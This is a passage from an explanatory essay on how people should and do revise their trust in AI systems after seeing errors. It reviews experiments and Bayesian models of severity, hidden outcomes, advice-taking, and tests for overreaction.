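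An observer that only counted errors would classify this as a gross overreaction. But a severe error can justify a large change in reliance even if the user infers nothing from it about accuracy. It can also be evidence about accuracy if severe errors make up a larger share of unreliable systems' errors, as in the earlier example of a chatbot's bizarre mistakes. A user who had already allowed for an occasional $2,000 error, though, has learned little about costs from seeing one.

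An experiment on severity therefore has to measure the expected error rate separately from the expected cost. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied the severity and timing of a single error. Their 364 participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting teenagers on social media. Each saw 14 images that a simulated AI had labelled, and learned the correct label after each one. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, which people in a preliminary study had rated as severe or minor. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5:

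| Condition | Error on first image | Error at random point | Error on last image | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Under the counting formula with a uniform prior, one error in 14 should leave a belief of 87.5%, compared with 93.8% after no errors, regardless of the error's severity or timing. In the ratings, however, a minor error left trust about where it was without an error, while a severe one lowered it.

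This looks like a response to how serious the errors were, and some of the comments support that reading. One participant wrote that the AI "was accurate overall but its mistakes were serious and unacceptable." But the trust questionnaire combined the seriousness of errors with their likelihood. Three of its twelve statements were about risk, such as whether using the AI could have negative consequences, and three were about its competence. Others were about whether people could depend on it. Freel and colleagues don't report how often participants in each condition expected the AI to be wrong, so participants may have given lower ratings because they expected more serious errors, more frequent errors or both.

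The evidence on timing is weaker than it appears in the table. Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, but when the researchers left out the groups that saw no error, the interaction between severity and timing was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). The two groups that saw no error also differed by 0.14 points, more than half the gap between the groups that saw a severe error at the beginning and at the end.

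Freel and colleagues also conclude that late, severe errors do more damage when the stakes are high, because significant differences between individual conditions appeared only in the military scenario. But when they tested whether the combined effect of severity and timing differed between the two scenarios, they found no significant difference (p = 0.58). Higher stakes may well increase the reaction, as the cost calculation predicts, but this experiment doesn't establish that they do.

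### When the outcome stays hidden

Participants in these experiments learned the correct answer whatever they chose. Outside the laboratory, people often find out whether an AI was right only if they act on a case. Suppose the 70% user from the first example stops using the AI after its error and no longer sees its answers. If the AI gets 37 of the next 50 questions right, someone who sees all 50 results should raise their estimate to 73%. The user saw none of them, so should stay at 69%, and it would be wrong to conclude that the user ignores good news.

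*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses a harder version of this problem mathematically. A supervisor, such as a doctor deciding whether to order biopsies, forms a judgement about each case and sees a machine's recommendation. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine is more or less accurate than their own judgement, but knows how accurate it would be in either case. The doctor orders a biopsy if the patient is likely enough to have the disease. Only a biopsy reveals whether the patient has it, so the doctor learns whether the machine was right only in the cases they biopsy. The doctor then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the machine is better.

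Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of disease is at least 10%. The doctor judges 75% of sick patients and 75% of healthy ones correctly. The machine is either better, getting 90% of each group right, or worse, getting 60% right. The doctor should therefore follow the machine if it is more likely than not to be the better kind, and otherwise follow their own judgement. The odds that the machine is the better kind rise by a factor of 1.5 (90/60) each time a biopsy shows it was right, and fall to a quarter of their previous value (10/40) each time a biopsy shows it was wrong.

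Suppose the machine really is better. This is what the doctor can expect to see among 400 patients, 40 of them sick:

| The doctor follows | Biopsies | Machine right | Machine wrong | Belief that the machine is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 72 | 36 | 36 | Falls |
| Their own judgement | 120 | 108 | 12 | Rises |

When the doctor follows the machine, they test only the patients it flags, so the 324 healthy patients it correctly clears go untested. Half of the recommendations the doctor can verify are false alarms, and each pair of one hit and one false alarm multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The doctor soon stops trusting the machine and returns to their own judgement. They then test some patients whom the machine would have cleared, and find that it is right nine times out of ten. Their trust recovers, they follow the machine again, and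 the cycle repeats.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this doubt never ends if the machine is better and the disease is rare enough. The dividing line is where the hits and false alarms of a better machine balance:

p × 0.9 × log(1.5) = (1 − p) × 0.1 × log(4)

Here p is the share of patients with the disease, and the solution is about 28%. Above that, if the machine is better, the doctor eventually becomes certain that it is. If the machine is worse, the doctor eventually recognises this when fewer than about 70% of patients have the disease, but above that level may become permanently convinced that the machine is better.

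A doctor who keeps overruling a machine that is right 90% of the time shouldn't be judged against an onlooker who knows the truth about every patient, because the doctor never sees most of the machine's successes. Compared with that onlooker, the doctor seems to overreact to false alarms. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, likewise says in its summary of the study that systematically overriding an algorithm needn't come from algorithm aversion.

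The doctor in the model isn't an ideal observer either, because the doctor ignores the cases without a biopsy. These cases contain information about the machine even though their outcomes are unknown. A better machine would flag 18% of all patients and a worse one 42%, so a doctor who noticed that this machine flags only 18% would have strong evidence that it is the better one, without testing anyone else. De Véricourt and Gurkan show in an appendix that a supervisor who also updates on unverified cases always ends up with the right answer. In this example, giving those cases more than about 31% of their proper weight is enough to resolve the doubt about the machine.

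So the correct benchmark is an ideal observer who sees only the outcomes the doctor sees but accounts for how they were selected. By that standard, the doctor reacts correctly to each false alarm but misjudges the silent cases. Telling the doctor to react less to errors would not address that mistake.

A doctor who regularly overrules a machine may be overreacting strongly to its individual errors or not overreacting at all. De Véricourt and Gurkan consider a supervisor who mistrusts the machine and gives its errors extra weight. In the biopsy example, a doctor who doubles the weight of every error never becomes sure whether the machine is better, and neither does one who weighs errors correctly. The doctor becomes certain that the better machine is worse only if the weight exceeds about 2.6 times the correct one.

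### Using an AI to learn about it

If people learn about an AI only by using it, each use gives them information as well as an answer. This changes the correct decision in the threshold example. After the error, the 70% user expects the AI to be right 68.7% of the time. They should stop using it if they will see its later answers anyway, or if only one question is left.

Suppose instead that they see its answers only when they rely on it. Letting the AI answer one more question lowers the chance of a correct answer by 1.3 percentage points. There is a 68.7% chance that it will be right, which would raise the estimate to 70.8%, or 0.8 points better than the user. If it is wrong, the user can stop. The expected gain from the trial is therefore:

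0.687 × 0.8 × (number of later questions) − 1.3

The net value of another trial is positive with as few as three later questions, so the user should keep using an AI that they believe is slightly worse than they are. If many questions remain, several more trials may be worthwhile. An onlooker who knew the user's beliefs but ignored the value of information would say the user had underreacted to the error.

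Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues didn't need to keep using the AI to learn about it, because they saw its answer even when they answered the question themselves. So we can't tell from their choices whether people value this information correctly.

Trials done only to test a machine are harder to justify when the stakes are high. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* assumes that the supervisor mainly wants the best decision in the case at hand, and a biopsy performed only as a test would expose one patient to harm to benefit later patients. A doctor may therefore be right to stop following the machine, even though someone with the same belief about an AI's accuracy should keep using it for trivia questions.

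## Whether there is one correct Bayesian answer

Ideal observers with different assumptions react differently to the same error, so researchers who call people "Bayesian" or "near-optimal" can mean different things. Suppose a company ships equal numbers of two AI systems, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and users can't tell which they have. The best estimate of a system's accuracy is 75% before it answers anything and 66% if its first answer is wrong. A user who knows what the company ships and lowers their estimate from 75% to 66% has beliefs that are optimal for the true process, meaning that nobody with the same evidence could forecast better on average.

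A user who wrongly thinks that nine in ten of the systems are the accurate kind should start at 87% and fall to 81%. These beliefs are consistent with the user's assumptions, but the final one is 15 points too high. Another user who knows the proportions but counts every error twice falls to 62%. A Bayesian model with an adjustable weight for errors, like Guo and Yang's, will describe this user perfectly even though the user is overreacting.

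Only the match with the true process justifies calling people near-optimal in the strong sense. An average slope near 1 is not enough, and the slope of 0.949 that Biswas and colleagues found after excluding every unchanged estimate is even weaker support.

### Learning which sources to trust

Some of the best evidence that people learn well about a source comes from fictional news stations, not AI. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, told participants that one of two policies, blue or green, was better in each round, with equal chances. A station then showed the votes of its five experts, and participants stated how likely it was that blue was the better policy. They spent 28 rounds with each of four stations, followed by six test rounds without feedback. Nobody told them what kinds of station they would meet:

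| Station | Chance that an expert votes blue when blue is better | Chance that an expert votes blue when green is better | Correct probability for blue after three blue votes out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Biased towards blue | 90% | 50% | 19% |

The task combines learning about a source with using its advice. In the first experiment, 123 people were shown the right answer after every round. By the end they followed the helpful station, largely ignored the random one and tended to believe the reverse of what the opposite one said. Most didn't work out how the biased station behaved. After three blue votes, their average answer was close to 50%, whereas an observer who started with a uniform prior and saw a typical set of 28 rounds would say about 23%.

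Schulz and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to each person. The model's values for how strongly the votes swayed people in the test rounds correlated at 0.92 with the participants' actual values. But the model had nine adjustable parameters, including ones for the starting belief, for forgetting, and for learning faster that a station is helpful than that it is unhelpful. So the correlation shows only that a flexible Bayesian model describes people well.

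The researchers also ran the model with a uniform prior and no fitted parameters, and it clearly outperformed the participants. With full feedback, people's average response to the votes was close to this model's, but individuals varied widely. In a second experiment, 111 people saw the votes of another, fairly reliable panel instead of the right answer. The unfitted model did almost as well as before, while people did much worse. At first they were wrong more often than right with the opposite station, and they eventually learned only to ignore it.

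A uniform prior is also an assumption, so even the unfitted model isn't the one correct observer. The prior implies that experts vote for the better policy 50% of the time on average, but the true figure across the four stations was 55%. The participants' fitted starting beliefs averaged 60% in the first experiment, which is no further from the true figure than the model's 50%.

In a study by Schulz and colleagues, participants learned that a station was helpful about as fast as they learned that it was unhelpful (a ratio of 1.09, not reliably different from 1). This counts against a general tendency to lose trust faster than the evidence warrants, at least when the source is an abstract symbol on a screen.

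### Weighing an AI's advice

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, studied how doctors use an AI's advice, not how they learn about the AI. The study is often cited for Bayesian behaviour with a real AI. In it, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 lesions from colonoscopy videos, then diagnosed the same lesions again at least two weeks later with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. They never learned which diagnoses were right, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to an AI error.

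Their accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. (Everyone did the unaided session first, so practice may explain part of the gain.) When the AI was right, its advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48. When it was wrong, the odds fell to 0.54 times what they had been. The endoscopists could tell good advice from bad partly because they judged the AI's confidence from how steadily it displayed the same diagnosis. The table shows how often each party was right at each level of confidence, and how often endoscopists who had disagreed with the AI came round to its diagnosis:

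| Confidence | Endoscopist right, unaided | Switched, by own confidence | AI right | Switched, by the AI's apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64% | 70% | 67% | 28% |
| Low | 69% | 74% | 72% | 44% |
| High | 81% | 67% | 86% | 83% |
| Very high | 85% | 60% | 91% | 89% |

Reverberi and colleagues call this behaviour "Bayesian-like", which fairly describes its direction. People switched more when the AI seemed sure and, on the whole, less when they were sure themselves. But the study doesn't establish that they switched the right amount. Endoscopists with very high confidence were right 85% of the time, and so was the AI on the lesions where they thought it had given a definite diagnosis. When the two disagreed in these cases, the endoscopists switched 60% of the time. That could be too much, too little or about right, depending on who tends to be right in such disagreements.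 The confidence experiment by Li and Steyvers doesn't settle this question either.

### When nobody knows how the advice arises

To calculate the correct Bayesian response, a researcher needs the probability of each piece of advice under each possible truth. Kovach and colleagues argue that people usually don't have those probabilities for a real AI, so there is no single correct calculation. Their experiment on guessing ages from photographs collected 60,252 pairs of estimates, one made before the AI's recommendation and one after. About half of the participants learned nothing about the AI. The others read that it was right about 76% of the time, answering "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and "under 21" for 70% of those who were under.

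These figures settle the benchmark only if the AI's mistakes are unrelated to what the participant has already seen in the photograph. In that case, an answer of "over 21" should multiply the odds that the person is over 21 by about 2.75, because the AI is about 2.75 times as likely to give that answer for someone over 21 as for someone under. But if the face looks very young, and the AI almost never answers "over 21" for such faces unless the person really is over 21, the odds should be multiplied by far more than 2.75. If the lighting in such pictures tends to make the AI wrongly answer "over 21", they should be multiplied by less. The participants knew the AI's average rates, but not its rates for faces like the one in front of them.

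A similar problem arises when doctors use AI. Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist's own reading of an X-ray gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of pneumonia, and so does the AI's prediction taken alone. If the two rely on independent signs, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI relies only on signs the radiologist already saw, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist who answers 89% has given the AI too little weight by the first calculation and too much by the second.

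Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with professional radiologists, which Kovach and colleagues describe. AI predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and they ignored the overlap between the two. Ignoring the overlap makes agreement with the AI seem more convincing than it is, so radiologists who underweight the AI don't necessarily change their beliefs too little in every case.

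The people judging ages also seemed to underweight the AI when Kovach and colleagues fitted a quasi-Bayesian model, which is Bayes' rule with adjustable weights on the earlier estimate and the recommendation. The weights were 0.78 and 0.51, where 1 is correct for both. (The model also allows for a general pull towards one answer.) Yet the same people moved much too far, by the stated rates, when the AI contradicted an estimate they had been almost sure of. Two other models, neither based on likelihoods, described this better:

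- The contraction rule moves every estimate part of the way towards a fixed belief. After "over 21", people moved 30% of the way towards 85%.
- Weighted inertial updating leaves an estimate alone if it already agrees with the recommendation. Otherwise it moves the estimate part of the way to 50%, and the fitted share was 56%.

The next table applies the fitted models to three estimates that the person is over 21, followed by the recommendation "over 21":

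| Estimate before | Bayes' rule with the stated rates | Quasi-Bayesian | Contraction | Inertial | Average observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 29% | 32% |
| 45% | 69% | 62% | 57% | 48% | about 53% |
| 95% | 98% | 95% | 92% | 95% | about 95% |

On the pooled data, the quasi-Bayesian model captured 42% of the predictable variation in people's estimates, while the contraction rule and inertial updating each captured about 91%. But when the models were compared for each participant separately, the quasi-Bayesian model predicted best for the largest group, 38%, compared with 34% for the contraction rule and 28% for inertial updating.

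If a rule that ignores likelihoods fits better, that doesn't prove that people reasoned badly. Kovach and colleagues point out that in some settings the full form of inertial updating gives exactly the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give for a suitably constructed process, though their own recommendations don't meet the conditions for this.

### Mistakes that only the user can see

Most of this experiment concerns how people use advice, but in one analysis Kovach and colleagues looked for a change in people's view of the AI itself. Participants never learned anyone's true age, so the researchers used rounds in which the AI must have seemed obviously wrong. In these rounds, a participant was at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, and the participant changed their estimate by five points or less. There were 3,122 such rounds, involving 264 people who had all changed at least one earlier estimate.

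Participants changed their estimate 10.7% of the time on the photograph after an "obvious mistake", compared with 22.0% in other rounds. This gap overstates any loss of trust, because people who seldom change their estimates are more likely both to produce an "obvious mistake" and to keep their estimate on the next photograph. After controls for differences between people, rounds and current estimates, the average move towards the AI's next recommendation was only 0.7 points smaller (p = 0.021). The controlled effects on whether people changed their estimate, and on how far they moved it in either direction, were too small to distinguish from zero.

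Judging whether even this reaction was too large requires knowing how much people should trust their own judgment. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is equally likely to be a kind that is right 90% of the time or a kind that is right 60% of the time. If the participant is 95% sure of an age and the AI disagrees, the chance that it is the more accurate kind should fall from 50% to 25%, almost as far as after a confirmed error (20%). But if people who feel 95% sure are right only 65% of the time, the disagreement should lower that chance only to 45%. An overconfident person can therefore lose far too much trust in an AI even if they reason correctly from how sure they feel.

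### Whether any reaction can be justified

Some prior strength can justify almost any single fall in an estimate, and suitable likelihoods can do the same for other beliefs. Suppose a user's belief that an AI is more accurate than they are falls from 60% to 10% after a single error. That would be correct if a more accurate AI made this kind of error 2.8% of the time and a less accurate one 37.5% of the time:

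new odds = 3/2 × 2.8/37.5 = 1/9

Short of complete certainty, any change in belief is consistent with Bayes' rule under some assumptions about the evidence. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that if the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average to the starting belief, some kind of evidence would produce exactly those beliefs. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) gives the precise condition under which a group's beliefs could have come from Bayes' rule with some set of subjective assumptions. For a belief about two possibilities, this condition rules out little except becoming unsure of something one had been completely certain about.

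But an assumption that justifies a reaction also affects what else the person should expect. The user who fell to 10% must have expected such an error one time in six, and must rise to 70% whenever it doesn't happen. If such errors turn out to happen half the time, the user's assumptions were wrong, and a user who still holds them after hundreds of answers is ignoring evidence.

In the age experiment, when participants were nearly sure that someone was under 21 and the AI disagreed, their estimates rose by 29 points on average. When they were nearly sure that someone was over 21 and the AI disagreed, their estimates fell by 20. When the AI agreed, estimates moved by less than a point. An ideal observer's expected change is zero, so the large moves can be correct only if participants expected the AI to contradict their most confident estimates less than 4% of the time.

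In fact, the AI contradicted participants at least about one time in seven. No ten-point range held more than 17.8% of the first estimates, so at most about 21,500 can have been that extreme, and the 3,122 "obvious mistakes" alone make up 15% of that number. Participants therefore either misjudged how often the AI would disagree with them, for up to 160 photographs, or didn't follow Bayes' rule. Alternatively, their first estimates, typically entered within about four seconds, may not have been what they really believed.

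### Telling people the process, or scoring their forecasts

An experimenter can remove most of the freedom to choose assumptions by telling participants how the evidence arises, as Edwards did with poker chips and Massey and Wu did with changing urns. For AI errors, this would mean telling people that a coin toss had assigned them one of two systems, one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. Everyone should then put the chance that the system's next answer is right at 75% before seeing any answers, and at 66% if the first answer is wrong.

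Telling people how accurate an AI is only helps set the benchmark if they believe it, though. At the end of the age experiment, people who had read that the AI was right 76% of the time estimated on average that it had been right 68% of the time. The average estimate was almost the same, 67%, among people who had not been given an accuracy figure. The two groups also updated in much the same way. A benchmark calculated from the 76% would fit the information these people were given, but apparently not what they believed.

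Another approach is to score forecasts against what happens next. If people say 66% after an error and the AI then gets 66% of its next answers right, their forecasts are accurate on average, whatever their prior was. This tests for optimal beliefs directly, without the researcher having to guess anyone's assumptions.

But the score is fair only if the experiment contains a realistic variety of AI systems. Suppose a researcher gives everyone the same system, which is right 75% of the time. An error doesn't change that accuracy, so anyone who lowers their estimate after seeing one, say from 75% to 66%, is scored as too pessimistic. The same drop would be exactly right if users were equally likely to get a system that is 90% accurate or one that is 60% accurate, because an error would then be evidence that they had the less accurate one.

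### Belief movement and uncertainty

A researcher who knows neither the process nor people's assumptions can still test for a pattern that Bayes' rule requires. Augenblick and Rabin compare how far a belief travels with how much uncertainty it removes. For a yes-or-no belief with probability π, they define

movement = the sum of (new π − old π)² over all changes

uncertainty = π × (1 − π)

Uncertainty is greatest, at 0.25, when π is 50%, and zero when the person is sure either way. For an ideal observer with a correct prior, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. This is because, for a single change, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (2 × old π − 1) × (old π − new π). The first bracket is fixed before the evidence arrives, and the second has an expected value of zero because an ideal observer can't expect its belief to rise or fall on average.

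Take the belief "this AI is more accurate than I am". A user is right 75% of the time, and the AI is right either 90% or 60% of the time, with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of 90%. The belief therefore starts at 67%. If the AI gets its first answer wrong, the odds fall to 1 to 2, and if it gets the next one right, they rise to 3 to 4. The belief goes from 67% to 33% to 43%, so:

movement = (0.667 − 0.333)² + (0.333 − 0.429)² = 0.120

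Uncertainty meanwhile went up, from 0.222 to 0.245. The user has changed their mind a good deal and ended up less sure than before, which looks like overreaction, though every step followed Bayes' rule. The table lists everything that could have happened:

| The AI's two answers | Chance | Belief | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 66% | 67%, 75%, 82% | 0.012 | 0.073 |
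| Right, wrong | 14% | 67%, 75%, 43% | 0.110 | −0.023 |
| Wrong, right | 14% | 67%, 33%, 43% | 0.120 | −0.023 |
| Wrong, wrong | 6% | 67%, 33%, 11% | 0.160 | 0.123 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty across all rows, but the two differ within each row. In every row that contains an error, movement is larger. A researcher who selected only users who had seen the AI fail would find average movement of 0.123 and an average reduction of 0.003, and might conclude that perfect Bayesians were greatly overreacting. The test therefore needs all the users, including the two-thirds who saw no errors.

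A single path of beliefs can be evidence of overreaction only if it is extreme, like the repeated 40-point swings in the earlier example. Here the same 5% limit would require 40 swings between 67% and 33%, and a tighter limit that Augenblick and Rabin derive would require 23. No single path can show underreaction, because someone whose belief hardly moves may have expected the evidence to be uninformative.

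With many people, the researcher can average the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction and check whether it is zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend total movement of at least 3, which in this example means about 60 users who each see two answers. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who changed their forecasts too much for one event tended to do so for others.

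### What the test misses

The test can miss unreasonable reactions to AI errors. When a belief is at 50%, the first bracket in the algebra is zero, so the test can't detect a problem with the next change, however unreasonable it is. People who ignore the AI's answers altogether also pass, because their beliefs show no movement and no reduction in uncertainty.

A user who always moves exactly half as far as the ideal observer also goes undetected, because half of a change with an expected value of zero also has an expected value of zero. The researcher can detect this user only by revealing whether the AI is more accurate and counting the final jump to 0% or 100%. After one correct answer in the example, the user would say there is a 71% chance that the AI is more accurate, but it is more accurate in 75% of such cases. The final jump is therefore upward more often than it would be for a Bayesian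 who said 71%. An experiment designed to find the kind of underreaction that Biswas and colleagues reported should therefore end by revealing whether the AI is more accurate.

Opposite mistakes can also cancel out, as they can in an average slope. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A correct answer from an AI that people already trust is weak evidence, and an error is much stronger evidence. If the same pattern holds for AI, people will overreact to each success and underreact to each error.

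Random noise in people's reports has the opposite effect, making them look as if they overreact. If reports are typically off by five points, noise adds about 0.005 to the movement measured for each change. In the example, the expected movement after the first answer is 0.028, so noise alone would produce an excess of 18%. In a simulation by Augenblick and Rabin with 20 rounds of stronger evidence, the same amount of noise produced an excess of 8%. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to the beliefs of AI agents, also measures how noise changes a rational actor's score. It adds a simpler test of whether an agent's current belief predicts the direction of its next change. Noise distorts this test too, because a report that is too high by accident will usually be followed by a lower one.

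The fact in question also has to stay fixed. If an AI keeps changing, it can be more accurate than the user one month and less accurate the next, so a reasonable belief about which is more accurate may never settle. The researcher can avoid this by asking about something that will have a definite answer, such as whether the AI will get more of the next 100 questions right than the user.

The most important condition is that people start with the right odds. Suppose that users give odds of 2 to 1 that the AI is the more accurate kind, as before, but only one in three of the systems actually is. Errors are then more common than the users expect. Even though they update correctly after the first answer, their average movement is 0.038 and their average reduction in uncertainty is 0.024, so movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by 57%. This is a realistic concern, because participants in the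 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion started out far too optimistic about the model. To tell excessive optimism from overreaction, a researcher would have to compare people's starting beliefs with the share of systems that turn out to be more accurate than their users.
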